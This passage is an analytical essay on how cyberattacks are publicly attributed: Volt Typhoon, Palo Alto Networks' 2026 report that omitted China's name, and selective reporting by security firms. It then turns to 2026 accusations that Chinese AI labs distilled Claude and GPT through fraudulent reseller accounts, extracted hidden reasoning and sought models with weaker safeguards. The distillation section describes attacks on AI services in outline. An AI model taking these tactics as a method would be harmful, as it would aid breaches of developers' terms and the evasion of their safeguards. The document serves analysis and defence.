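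Beijing's public position did not change. When American authorities seized domains in August 2026 that they said Chinese state hackers had used, Beijing warned Washington against "smearing" it, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026). The hacking apparently continued too. In October 2026, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the American telecoms company Lumen, described a newer Volt Typhoon network called Silent Train, which hides behind a fast-changing set of hacked devices. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation had lasted three years.

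### What an outsider can check

Florian Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argues in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that the public record of hacking is skewed even before anyone disputes an attribution. Attackers hide, victims often stay quiet, and governments reveal the cases that suit them. Most security companies are Western, and they seldom expose Western operations. Firms such as Kaspersky and Qihoo 360 report some of the missing cases, but they have home governments too. Outsiders who cannot find a neutral firm can still separate the claims that other people can test from those they cannot.

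| Claim | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky: the clue to Lazarus was a forgery | The mismatch between the header and the rest of the file | Very little |
| Kaspersky: one team made the Equation Group's tools | The code, and the names that match leaked documents | The number of victims |
| Microsoft: Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group | Whether the same commands appear on the outsider's own network | The link to China |
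| CVERC: Volt Typhoon is the Dark Power gang | The overlapping addresses | That the overlap means a single group; the anonymous source |
| CVERC: the United States staged Volt Typhoon | That Marble can insert foreign text | That anyone used Marble in these break-ins |

The table does not rank the claims by likelihood. Microsoft's attribution of Volt Typhoon to China is hard to check, but several other companies have reported Volt Typhoon intrusions, and the Geneva account supports the attribution. CVERC cites facts that can be checked, but they do not support its conclusion.

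Publishing more evidence does not always help, either. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, many people doubted the claim. The FBI's director then revealed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their internet addresses. Egloff thinks this weakened the government's case, because critics could now propose other explanations for that detail. Kaspersky's work on the Olympics may have been more convincing because other researchers could repeat its test, whereas the FBI only described its evidence.

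An accused state can also use a fake identity to dispute the accusation. In June 2016 CrowdStrike blamed Russian groups for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The next day an online persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be the hacker. American prosecutors later identified Guccifer 2.0 as a creation of the GRU. The US government did not officially accuse Russia until October, and Egloff argues that its silence left room for doubts that lasted for years.

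Governments have responded by making accusations together. All five members of the Five Eyes condemned the NotPetya attack, and Britain's attorney general argued that the more states take part in attribution, the more certain it becomes. That is true only if each state makes its own assessment, and Egloff notes that New Zealand joined the condemnation without doing so.

Kristen Eichensehr argues in *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* that legal standards should govern public accusations against states. A University of Oxford summary of Egloff's work calls for international institutions that would make attributions easier to trust. Egloff proposes that universities in different countries examine the evidence and check each other, since a group spread across rival states would be harder to dismiss as anyone's mouthpiece.

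Universities would first need their own data. Egloff observes that researchers mostly study what companies and governments have already published. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for a European research database, lists Volt Typhoon as a Chinese state-sponsored group, and its summary cites Microsoft's report and the accompanying Five Eyes warning.

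## What firms leave out: Palo Alto Networks in 2026 and the studies of selective reporting

Outsiders can test a forged file header or compare lists of internet addresses only after somebody publishes them. A security company can also distort the record by omitting information, which is much harder to notice. In February 2026 the American company Palo Alto Networks described a spying campaign that had reached into 37 countries but did not say which state was behind it. The omission became public because two people told Reuters what an earlier draft had contained.

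### The ban and the Shadow Campaigns report

On 14 January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had told domestic companies to stop using software from roughly a dozen American and Israeli security companies, citing national security. Ji reported in *These cybersecurity stocks are falling as U.S.-China tensions hit a new corner* that shares in Fortinet, one of the American companies, were down 4.1% before the market opened. Reuters later reported that the ban covered about 15 vendors, including Palo Alto Networks.

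China could have had reasons for the ban unrelated to threat reports. Security software has deep access to the machines it protects, and the United States acted on the same concern when it banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. Whatever the motive, the ban reminded foreign vendors how much business Beijing could take away.

Three weeks later, on 5 February, Unit 42, the company's research arm, published its findings on a group it called TGR-STA-1030. Over the previous year the group had broken into at least 70 organisations, including five national police or border agencies and three finance ministries. In November and December 2025 it had also scanned government systems linked to 155 countries. Unit 42 assessed "with high confidence" that the group was a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia", but did not name the country.

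The evidence it published went a good deal further:

- The hackers' activity routinely matched the time zone GMT+8, which China shares with several other places.
- The original file name of one piece of malware was DiaoYu, Chinese for "fishing". One hacker used the handle "JackMa", the name of the co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba.
- When the hackers' relays failed, they sometimes connected directly from a network numbered AS9808. Unit 42 said only that it belonged to an internet provider "in the group's region". Public registries list AS9808 under China Mobile.
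- The hackers scanned Czech government systems in the weeks after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. They scanned Honduran ones a month before an election in which both candidates were open to restoring relations with Taiwan.

Unit 42 also argued that foreign spies would be extremely unlikely to send their traffic through a country that censors and inspects it. Together with the AS9808 connections, this nearly amounts to an argument that the hackers were in China. Elsewhere Unit 42 wrote of "an Asian nation" and "an Asian mining firm", even in a passage that named the Chinese company Zhejiang Huayou Cobalt.

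Journalists readily linked the campaign to China. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) noted the same day that the apparent interests and some of the targets resembled those of past Chinese operations. SecurityWeek's *Cyberspy Group Hacked Governments and Critical Infrastructure in 37 Countries* said that the company had named no country "but evidence points to China".

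### What the draft contained

The following week, Reuters reported that a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing, in a story that Insurance Journal carried. Its two anonymous sources said that Unit 42's researchers were confident of the link, and that executives ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. The sources did not name the executives or give the draft's exact wording.

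Palo Alto Networks first said in a statement that "Attribution is irrelevant." Its spokeswoman, Nicole Hockin, then said the missing attribution was unrelated to "procurement regulations in China" and called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false". She said the company had chosen its language based on "how to best inform and protect governments".

The reply has some merit. A ministry that wants to find the intruders needs technical details, and Unit 42 published 12 internet addresses, 12 domain names and the fingerprints of several malicious files. It had also notified the victims and shared its indicators with other security companies. The TGR prefix marks a temporary group, and Unit 42 said it was still working out which organisation was responsible.

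That does not explain why Palo Alto Networks withheld the country. The company had attributed hacks to China as recently as September 2025. In March 2026 Unit 42 attributed another set of intrusions, CL-UNK-1068, to "a Chinese threat actor", also with high confidence, although it had not decided whether the hackers were spies or criminals. CL-UNK-1068 was only a cluster, a step below a temporary group in Unit 42's ranking. Unit 42 therefore gave the hackers' nationality in this case but withheld it in a better established one.

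The company also had a lot to lose in China, where its website listed five offices and Reuters found more than 70 people on LinkedIn who said they worked for it. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who has studied the history of attribution, told Reuters that a company with local staff has to ask whether naming a state puts them at risk. The Reuters account is probably right, because it fits the motive, the timing and the contents of the report, but it depends on two unnamed people whom the company contradicts.

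Leaving out the country's name matters more for judging whether states keep their promises than for defending networks. Most of the victims were government bodies, which are ordinary targets for spies. But the hackers also got into a Taiwanese supplier of power equipment, where Unit 42 believed they could read business files. Another victim was an Indonesian airline that was negotiating to buy American aircraft while a rival seller was trying to win its business. Those two break-ins could bear on the G20 members' 2015 promise not to steal business secrets by hacking, but nobody can judge whether a particular state broke that promise if the hackers are traced only to "Asia".

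### Six months later

If executives hoped vaguer wording would protect the company, it did not do so for long. On 6 August 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a review of Palo Alto Networks products sold in the country. According to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026), the aims were to keep critical infrastructure stable, prevent cybersecurity risks and safeguard national security. The announcement contained no accusation and no date for a result. eSecurity Planet's *China Opens Cybersecurity Review of Palo Alto Networks Products* (2026) adds that the regulator's Cybersecurity Review Office is in charge.

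The Next Web's *China opens a cybersecurity review into Palo Alto Networks* explains that a review can restrict a company's sales to critical sectors while it is under way. The same regulator's 2023 review of the American chipmaker Micron took about seven weeks, and ended with the regulator telling operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products.

The regulator did not say what had prompted the review, so there is no way to tell whether the February report played any part. Meanwhile, according to a summary by the cloud-security company Aviatrix, a second March report from Unit 42 did attribute years of spying on military organisations in Southeast Asia to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. But in an April update on TGR-STA-1030, Unit 42 again did not attribute the group to any country, though it said the group was still active and had recently focused on Central and South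 America.

The March reports rule out the simplest explanation, that the company had stopped accusing China altogether. Perhaps executives worried only about the earlier campaign, because it was certain to make headlines or because it touched so many of China's diplomatic interests. Or the Reuters story may have made further silence embarrassing. That would be good news for anyone who relies on these companies, but the dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

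### Pressure from Washington

American companies also have reasons to be careful about their own government. In 2020 President Trump dismissed Chris Krebs, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, for rejecting claims that fraud had decided that year's presidential election. On 9 April 2025, when Krebs was an executive at the security company SentinelOne, Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to revoke Krebs's security clearance and to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs. The memorandum named SentinelOne as one of these organisations.

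A clearance lets an employee see classified information, and some government contracts require one. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its staff held clearances and that it did not expect a material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within days. Reuters asked more than 30 American security companies about the memorandum, and almost all declined to comment or did not answer.

Trump was punishing Krebs for statements about an election, not SentinelOne for a threat report, and there is no sign that the company softened its research afterwards. Tom Hegel, a SentinelOne researcher, was among the outsiders who told Reuters in February 2026 that the activity Palo Alto Networks had described fitted a pattern of campaigns linked to China. But an American company takes no political risk in Washington by accusing China. Accusing an American agency would be a harder test of a company's independence,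 and there is little record of such accusations.

Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, observed that US threat-intelligence companies avoid publicly attributing operations to the American government. They compared this with the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state-sponsored incidents, which attributed 22 at least partly to the United States. American operations do become public, but American security companies are not usually the ones to name the sponsor. Kaspersky, a Russian company, exposed the Equation Group.

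Part of the explanation is innocent, because American companies probably have few customers in the places that American spies most want to hack. American agencies may also be better at hiding. Reluctance very likely plays a part too, because many of these companies sell to the government and hire its former hackers, who remain bound by secrecy rules. The available evidence does not show how much each reason contributes.

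Romanosky and Boudreaux also saw a risk to the American government, which could lose its standing as a source if victims, journalists and foreign governments get used to asking companies who was behind an attack. An administration that feels sidelined has a further reason to want influence over what companies publish.

### Victims who cannot pay

The Palo Alto Networks case concerns one missing word, while Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, looked for whole categories of attack that companies leave out. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, of which security companies wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. The largest source of the independent reports was probably the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which Deibert directs and which studies the hacking of activists and journalists.

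The researchers coded each report for whether it discussed attacks on civil society, meaning groups such as charities, activists and journalists, and how prominently. Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed such attacks. The attacks were the main subject of 22 reports (4%), a secondary subject of 30, and a passing mention in another 30. Only eight company reports tracked who was targeted with commercial spyware, the surveillance programs that private vendors sell to governments.

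Company reports can leave out civil society even when hackers target it heavily. In one phishing campaign by APT28, the Russian group also called Sofacy, SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two made it a priority. Someone reading those reports would have thought the group was interested almost entirely in governments and big companies.

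The selection also affected which states came under suspicion. When companies attributed attacks on civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 cases out of 40. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to countries that did not appear in the company reports, including Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. One of the UN's non-binding norms of 2015 is that states should respect human rights online. Anyone who relied on company reports to see which governments were ignoring that norm would have missed most of the American partners that the centres identified.

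Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the companies make money. Public reports mainly advertise the companies' paid products, which are private intelligence reports and protection. Companies therefore favour reporting on operations that use a new technique, involve a famous hacking group and threaten victims who resemble potential customers. Attacks on activists often meet none of these criteria, since a simple phishing email is enough to get in and the victims have no budget. The researchers quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then at Kaspersky, describing the purpose of a public report as "a PR-coup".

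Another possible explanation is that companies do not see the attacks on activists. Activists rarely buy their software, so hacking an activist sets off no alert. The statistics cannot separate commercial choice from poor visibility, and the researchers accept that their coding does not establish a cause. But one of their case studies shows that at least two companies left out information they had. It concerned Tropic Trooper, a group that had attacked Tibetan activists. PwC cited Citizen Lab's work on the group but did not mention the Tibetan victims. Trend Micro described the group's targets as governments, healthcare, transport and high-tech companies, although its own list of technical evidence included a domain name beginning "tibetnews".

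The comparison has its own weakness, because the independent centres choose to study civil society. Their reports show that the missing attacks exist, but not what share of all hacking they make up. The data also end in 2018. The researchers describe what they found as a failure of omission rather than deliberate discrimination, and the evidence supports no stronger charge.

### What customers may not repeat

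Paying customers can get some of the information missing from public reports, but they mostly cannot pass it on. In *The CTI Oligopoly’s Contractual Firewall*, a 2026 conference paper, Hagen examined 34 public documents, such as licences, terms of service and price lists, from 15 commercial threat-intelligence providers. Twelve of the providers prohibited customers from redistributing what they bought. The other three, Microsoft and the European companies EclecticIQ and Sekoia, allowed it within limits.

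IBM's terms, for example, prohibit sharing outside the licensed organisation without written permission. Hagen calls the combined effect a "contractual firewall" that keeps defenders from helping each other. It also keeps evidence from anyone trying to judge a state's conduct. A ministry that subscribes to a private report naming an attack's sponsor might be unable to publish it or show it to the accused government.

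Hagen found that caps on automated downloads make it impractical to retrieve historical data in bulk. A researcher would need that data to check a long-term trend, such as the fall in Chinese intrusions that FireEye reported in 2016.

The market is also concentrated. Hagen cites industry estimates that the five to ten largest vendors take 50% to 80% of global revenue. Of the 15 companies in the sample, 12 are based in the United States. A few mostly American companies therefore decide how much of the best evidence becomes public.

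Hagen's findings are based on standard public terms, and a government could negotiate better ones. The sample clause from Palo Alto Networks also concerns transferring the company's software, not sharing its findings, so the evidence for some entries is weaker than the count suggests.

### Which way each incentive pushes

Four commercial interests recur in these cases, and they do not all push a report in the same direction.

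| Incentive | What it encourages | What it discourages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Quick, confident accounts of dramatic attacks | Routine attacks; admitting doubt | CrowdStrike's post three weeks after the 2015 agreement |
| Paying customers | Threats to industries that buy protection | Naming victims; covering people who cannot pay; giving away the best evidence | 22 of 629 company reports focused on civil society |
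| Government contracts | Accusing the government's rivals | Accusing the government or its allies | Few American companies name American operations |
| Market access | Vague labels such as "Asia" | Naming a state that can close its market or threaten staff | Palo Alto Networks in February 2026 |

Publicity and government contracts both give an American company with no business in China a reason to accuse China, so the risk is that it will claim too much. A company with offices in Shanghai has the same two incentives, but also a strong one not to accuse China. The two companies could publish different conclusions from identical evidence about an intrusion, and a reader who didn't know about their sales would think they disagreed about the facts.

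The incentives also explain why Palo Alto Networks lost little by softening its report. A campaign in 37 countries is news whoever is behind it, so the firm kept the publicity and left out only the part that could cause trouble in Beijing.

### Do rivals punish silence?

The usual defence of private reporting is that the market keeps firms honest. Competitors can exploit a company's false accusation, and customers have no use for an analyst who is often wrong. The earlier cases support this. Outsiders found geographical mistakes in Mandiant's 2013 report within days, FireEye told a reporter that it was premature to infer economic espionage from CrowdStrike's first three weeks of data, and ThreatMon withdrew addresses it had come to doubt.

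All those corrections began with a published claim that somebody could test. Critics can't test an omission unless they already know what is missing. In the Palo Alto Networks case, they found out through luck and professional habit. Two people were willing to talk, Unit 42 had published enough technical detail for readers to work out the answer, and other companies had seen the same hackers. Unit 42's report gives the group's other name as UNC6619, a placeholder of the kind Mandiant uses.

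Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026) reported that on 25 February two rivals, Google and Mandiant, announced that they had disrupted a separate espionage group with 53 victims, and said openly that they suspected it of links to China. The Strategist's *If we can’t name China’s cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank, had already contrasted Google's plain language about China with Palo Alto Networks' silence. But Google has less to lose in China, which has blocked most of its consumer services for years, so its openness is weak evidence that a company with more to lose there would do the same.

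Palo Alto Networks faced little punishment beyond an awkward news story and some hostile commentary. It did not withdraw the wording, and it still named no country in April. The Strategist argues that governments should reward companies for open attribution, which would hardly be necessary if customers already did so. It proposes, for instance, barring companies with operations in China from the advanced-technology work of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

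That rule would certainly make companies less afraid to accuse China, though it wouldn't make them freer to accuse other countries. It would also tie their income more closely to three governments that hack other countries themselves, which would strengthen the incentive that already keeps American companies quiet about American operations.

Competition works best at correcting an omission when only one company has a reason for it. SentinelOne had no reason to protect Palo Alto Networks' sales in China, and within about a week it named the country that Palo Alto had left out. Competition works badly when every competitor has the same reason to leave something out. No American company gains a commercial advantage by exposing the National Security Agency, and none wins customers by investigating the hacking of activists who cannot pay. In both areas the missing evidence has come from people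 with a different source of income or home government, such as Citizen Lab, which depends on a university and charitable foundations, and Kaspersky in Moscow.

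## Copying AI models: the distillation accusations of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT models, publicly accused Chinese competitors of sending their models millions of questions and training new models on the answers. Google, which owns both Mandiant and the Gemini models, made a similar complaint, so it is now both a threat-intelligence firm and a target. Unlike security companies, which watch their customers' networks, AI companies watch their own services and can see what every account asks. AI companies are also the alleged victims, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

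### Three ways to copy a model

A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner. Distillation requires only the model's answers. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the replies and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model can pick up much of the stronger one's skill, though it does not become an exact copy.

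Much distillation is lawful. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some, including OpenAI, offer business customers tools for distillation. Distilling a model is a breach of contract when its owner's terms forbid it. The same question to a model can therefore be permitted or forbidden, depending on who is asking and what they agreed to.

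Many recent models also reason in writing before they answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning because a competitor could learn a lot from it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, describes this reasoning as a prime target for copiers.

| Act | What the copier gets | Evidence it leaves | Who holds the evidence |
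|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The model itself | Logins, file access and large transfers | The developer, its cloud provider and any investigators they hire |
| Distilling against the owner's terms | Answers, sometimes with hidden reasoning | Account, payment and request records; the copier's training data | The developer, resellers of access, and the copier |
| Lawful distillation | Answers, with permission | The same records, plus a licence or contract | The developer and its customer |

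### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

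| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated accounts with shared payment methods; request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
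| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%.

Anthropic looked at patterns of requests to decide whether a customer was distilling its models. A request for a careful data analysis is innocent by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like someone building a training set. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every common method of extracting reasoning also has harmless uses, so patterns can mislead. To identify the customer, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors.

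The link to named researchers at DeepSeek is the kind of evidence that made the UglyGorilla trail persuasive in Mandiant's 2013 report. In the MiniMax case, nearly half of the traffic moved to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release. This suggests a competitor working quickly, but it could be any competitor. The match with MiniMax's product plans is more specific evidence.

Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions and wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post describes the evidence but includes no internet addresses, account records or sample metadata, so readers can test less than they could with the 3,000 indicators Mandiant provided.

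### Later figures and other accusers

Eleven days earlier, on 12 February, OpenAI had sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and describing accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The memo also mentioned Chinese university laboratories. Google published a threat tracker on the same practice early in the year.

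Anthropic then made an accusation involving a much larger company, Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a 10 June letter to two US senators in which Anthropic blamed people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), brought the number of laboratories accused since February to seven. It gave totals for five of them, each covering a different period, so the daily averages below (total divided by days) allow a fairer comparison.

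| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

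Moonshot has the second-largest total, but DeepSeek's average daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest fortnight, so the averages are only a rough guide. If the June and September figures for Alibaba use the same method, its operators averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed.

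The totals also include more than copied answers. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in one ten-day period served to clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build their training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and showed its customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own model, Kimi.

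Anthropic was less open in September about how it had identified each company. This matters because the resellers' accounts, like the hacked routers that Volt Typhoon used, may each serve more than one actor. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The content of the requests may be better evidence than the accounts that sent them. SenseTime, another of the seven, used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor its training runs. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to a rival American model because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker, and Anthropic could see that this was their reason. If these reports are accurate, engineers at the accused companies were describing their work to the company whose models they were copying, which gave Anthropic a view that no security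 firm had into Unit 61398.

Two of the cases depend on less direct evidence. SenseTime also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which leaves nothing in Anthropic's logs. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers bought conversations much harder to stop than direct requests. In the other case, Anthropic concluded that MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. The report does not name the shell company, so outsiders cannot look it up in a business register.

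OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw the first low-level activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. According to Johnson, OpenAI shut the operation down on 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The operators had got a model to write out reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide. OpenAI could not say whether all the activity was connected, but attributed the "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. It gave no technical evidence for that and told Johnson it was withholding details "for security reasons".

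Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot using a similar method against Claude between May and July. Two competing companies therefore linked the same laboratory to the method at about the same time, which is the best corroboration in the public record. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic also saw DeepSeek use the method, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

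Anthropic now presents its findings much as a security company would. It assigns numbers to groups (Alibaba's operators are GTG-16005), and its September report covers Russian spies and criminal gangs as well as distillation. The report gives domain names, an internet address and app identifiers for a network of deceptive dating apps, but nothing comparable for the seven laboratories. Outsiders can therefore check the dating-app case more easily than the accusation against Alibaba. Resellers' addresses might be of little use to readers, though, and publishing them could warn the operators.

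### The American government's advisory

American officials adopted the accusation quickly. In a White House memo of 23 April, two months after Anthropic's first disclosure, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of industrial-scale copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). By comparison, more than three years passed between CrowdStrike's 2015 warning and Rosenstein's accusation.

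On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They wrote that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

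Five of the six companies are also among Anthropic's seven. The agencies' sixth was StepFun, and Anthropic's other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is limited corroboration, because the agencies probably got much of their information from the American companies. Those companies' logs are the obvious source for a list of which Claude and GPT models each laboratory had questioned. The agencies may also have had their own intelligence, particularly for their claims about which Chinese model each set of answers went into.

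Some of those claims are hard to reconcile with other facts. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But two of the twelve were released after that period, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model than Claude Opus, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot names only Opus, although the company acknowledged elsewhere in its report that one distillation case had involved its strongest models.

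The advisory gives defenders useful guidance but does little to help a sceptic decide whether Alibaba was responsible. WaterISAC (2026), an information-sharing body for American water utilities, notes in its summary that the agencies matched the tactics to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and described several new ones. A model provider can search its own records for these tactics.

### Would government awareness break a promise?

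The agencies wrote twice in the advisory that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, but gave no reason in either passage. On the scale that American intelligence agencies normally use, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%.

There are reasons to think Chinese officials knew about the distillation. American companies had been complaining about it in public since early 2025, and the Chinese state takes a close interest in its AI companies. But after those complaints, awareness could mean little more than having read the news. Officials could also have known about the distillation without knowing that it sent customers' data to an American company, and they probably did not know that. According to Anthropic's September findings, the customer questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude included surveillance footage from a user Anthropic thought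 likely to be linked to the Chinese army, and work on a police case-management system. It is hard to believe that Beijing would knowingly have allowed this.

No state appears to have promised anything specifically about distillation. The nearest commitments are the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to "conduct or knowingly support" commercial hacking and the similar G20 norm. Officials' awareness of the copying would satisfy only the word "knowingly". To show support, an accuser would need evidence that officials had ordered the copying, paid for it, supplied access or helped to hide it. The advisory alleges none of those things in the passages about awareness.

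An accuser would have to prove less under the UN's non-binding norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, since showing that the state knew and did not act could be enough. But the norm concerns acts that are wrongful under international law, and a private company's breach of another company's terms of use probably is not one.

Even with proof of state support, a lawyer for China could argue that no theft took place because the companies sent questions to a service that answers them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* acknowledges that the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database. The case for treating hidden reasoning as a trade secret is stronger than the case for ordinary answers, because the developers take steps to conceal it. Anthropic also alleges that the resellers used stolen payment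 cards and access credentials, which would be a crime in most countries, though the resellers, rather than the companies, might be responsible.

Commercial purpose is far easier to show than it was in 2015, when CrowdStrike had to infer it from its customers' industries. The alleged copiers in 2026 are companies that sell rival products, and the September report describes them putting the answers into those products. The weak points in the accusations are now the state's role and the meaning of "theft".

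### China's answer

China replied on 9 September, the day after the advisory and a few weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urging the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had not responded to requests for comment.

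In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to discuss AI in a dialogue that the two countries' presidents had agreed to hold.

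When the United States accused APT10 in 2018, China denied stealing anything. This time the ministry mostly defended distillation itself. It did not address the fake accounts, the stolen cards or the customers whose questions allegedly went to Claude. Its comparison with American companies is also weak if it refers, as seems likely, to models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to use, because distilling those may be lawful.

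The ministry's point about the law is stronger. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Without a specific law or treaty, the accusation depends on the companies' terms of use, and on fraud laws where someone used stolen credentials.

### How much does distillation explain?

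The American accusers disagree about how much the copying helped Chinese companies. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on it. The agencies called copying the core of the companies' work. CNAS lists it as one of three ways to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and closing the gap in computing power.

The number of exchanges alone does not show how much a developer gained from copying. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure came to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million tokens, a small amount next to the trillions used to train large models. However, copied answers are most useful late in training, when developers use far smaller sets of examples to teach a model to reason or write software. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 755 billion tokens, a substantial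 amount.

Anthropic wrote that in its own experiments distillation gave a significant boost with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The copying could therefore have helped a lot, but the experiments do not show how much it helped a particular Chinese model, which also depends on the skill of the company's researchers, its other data and its chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI industry. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

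Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a rougher test. According to the same article, the company claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. If copied answers are the core of Chinese development, progress at the accused companies should slow noticeably over the next few generations of models. If it does not, distillation was probably less important than the agencies claimed.

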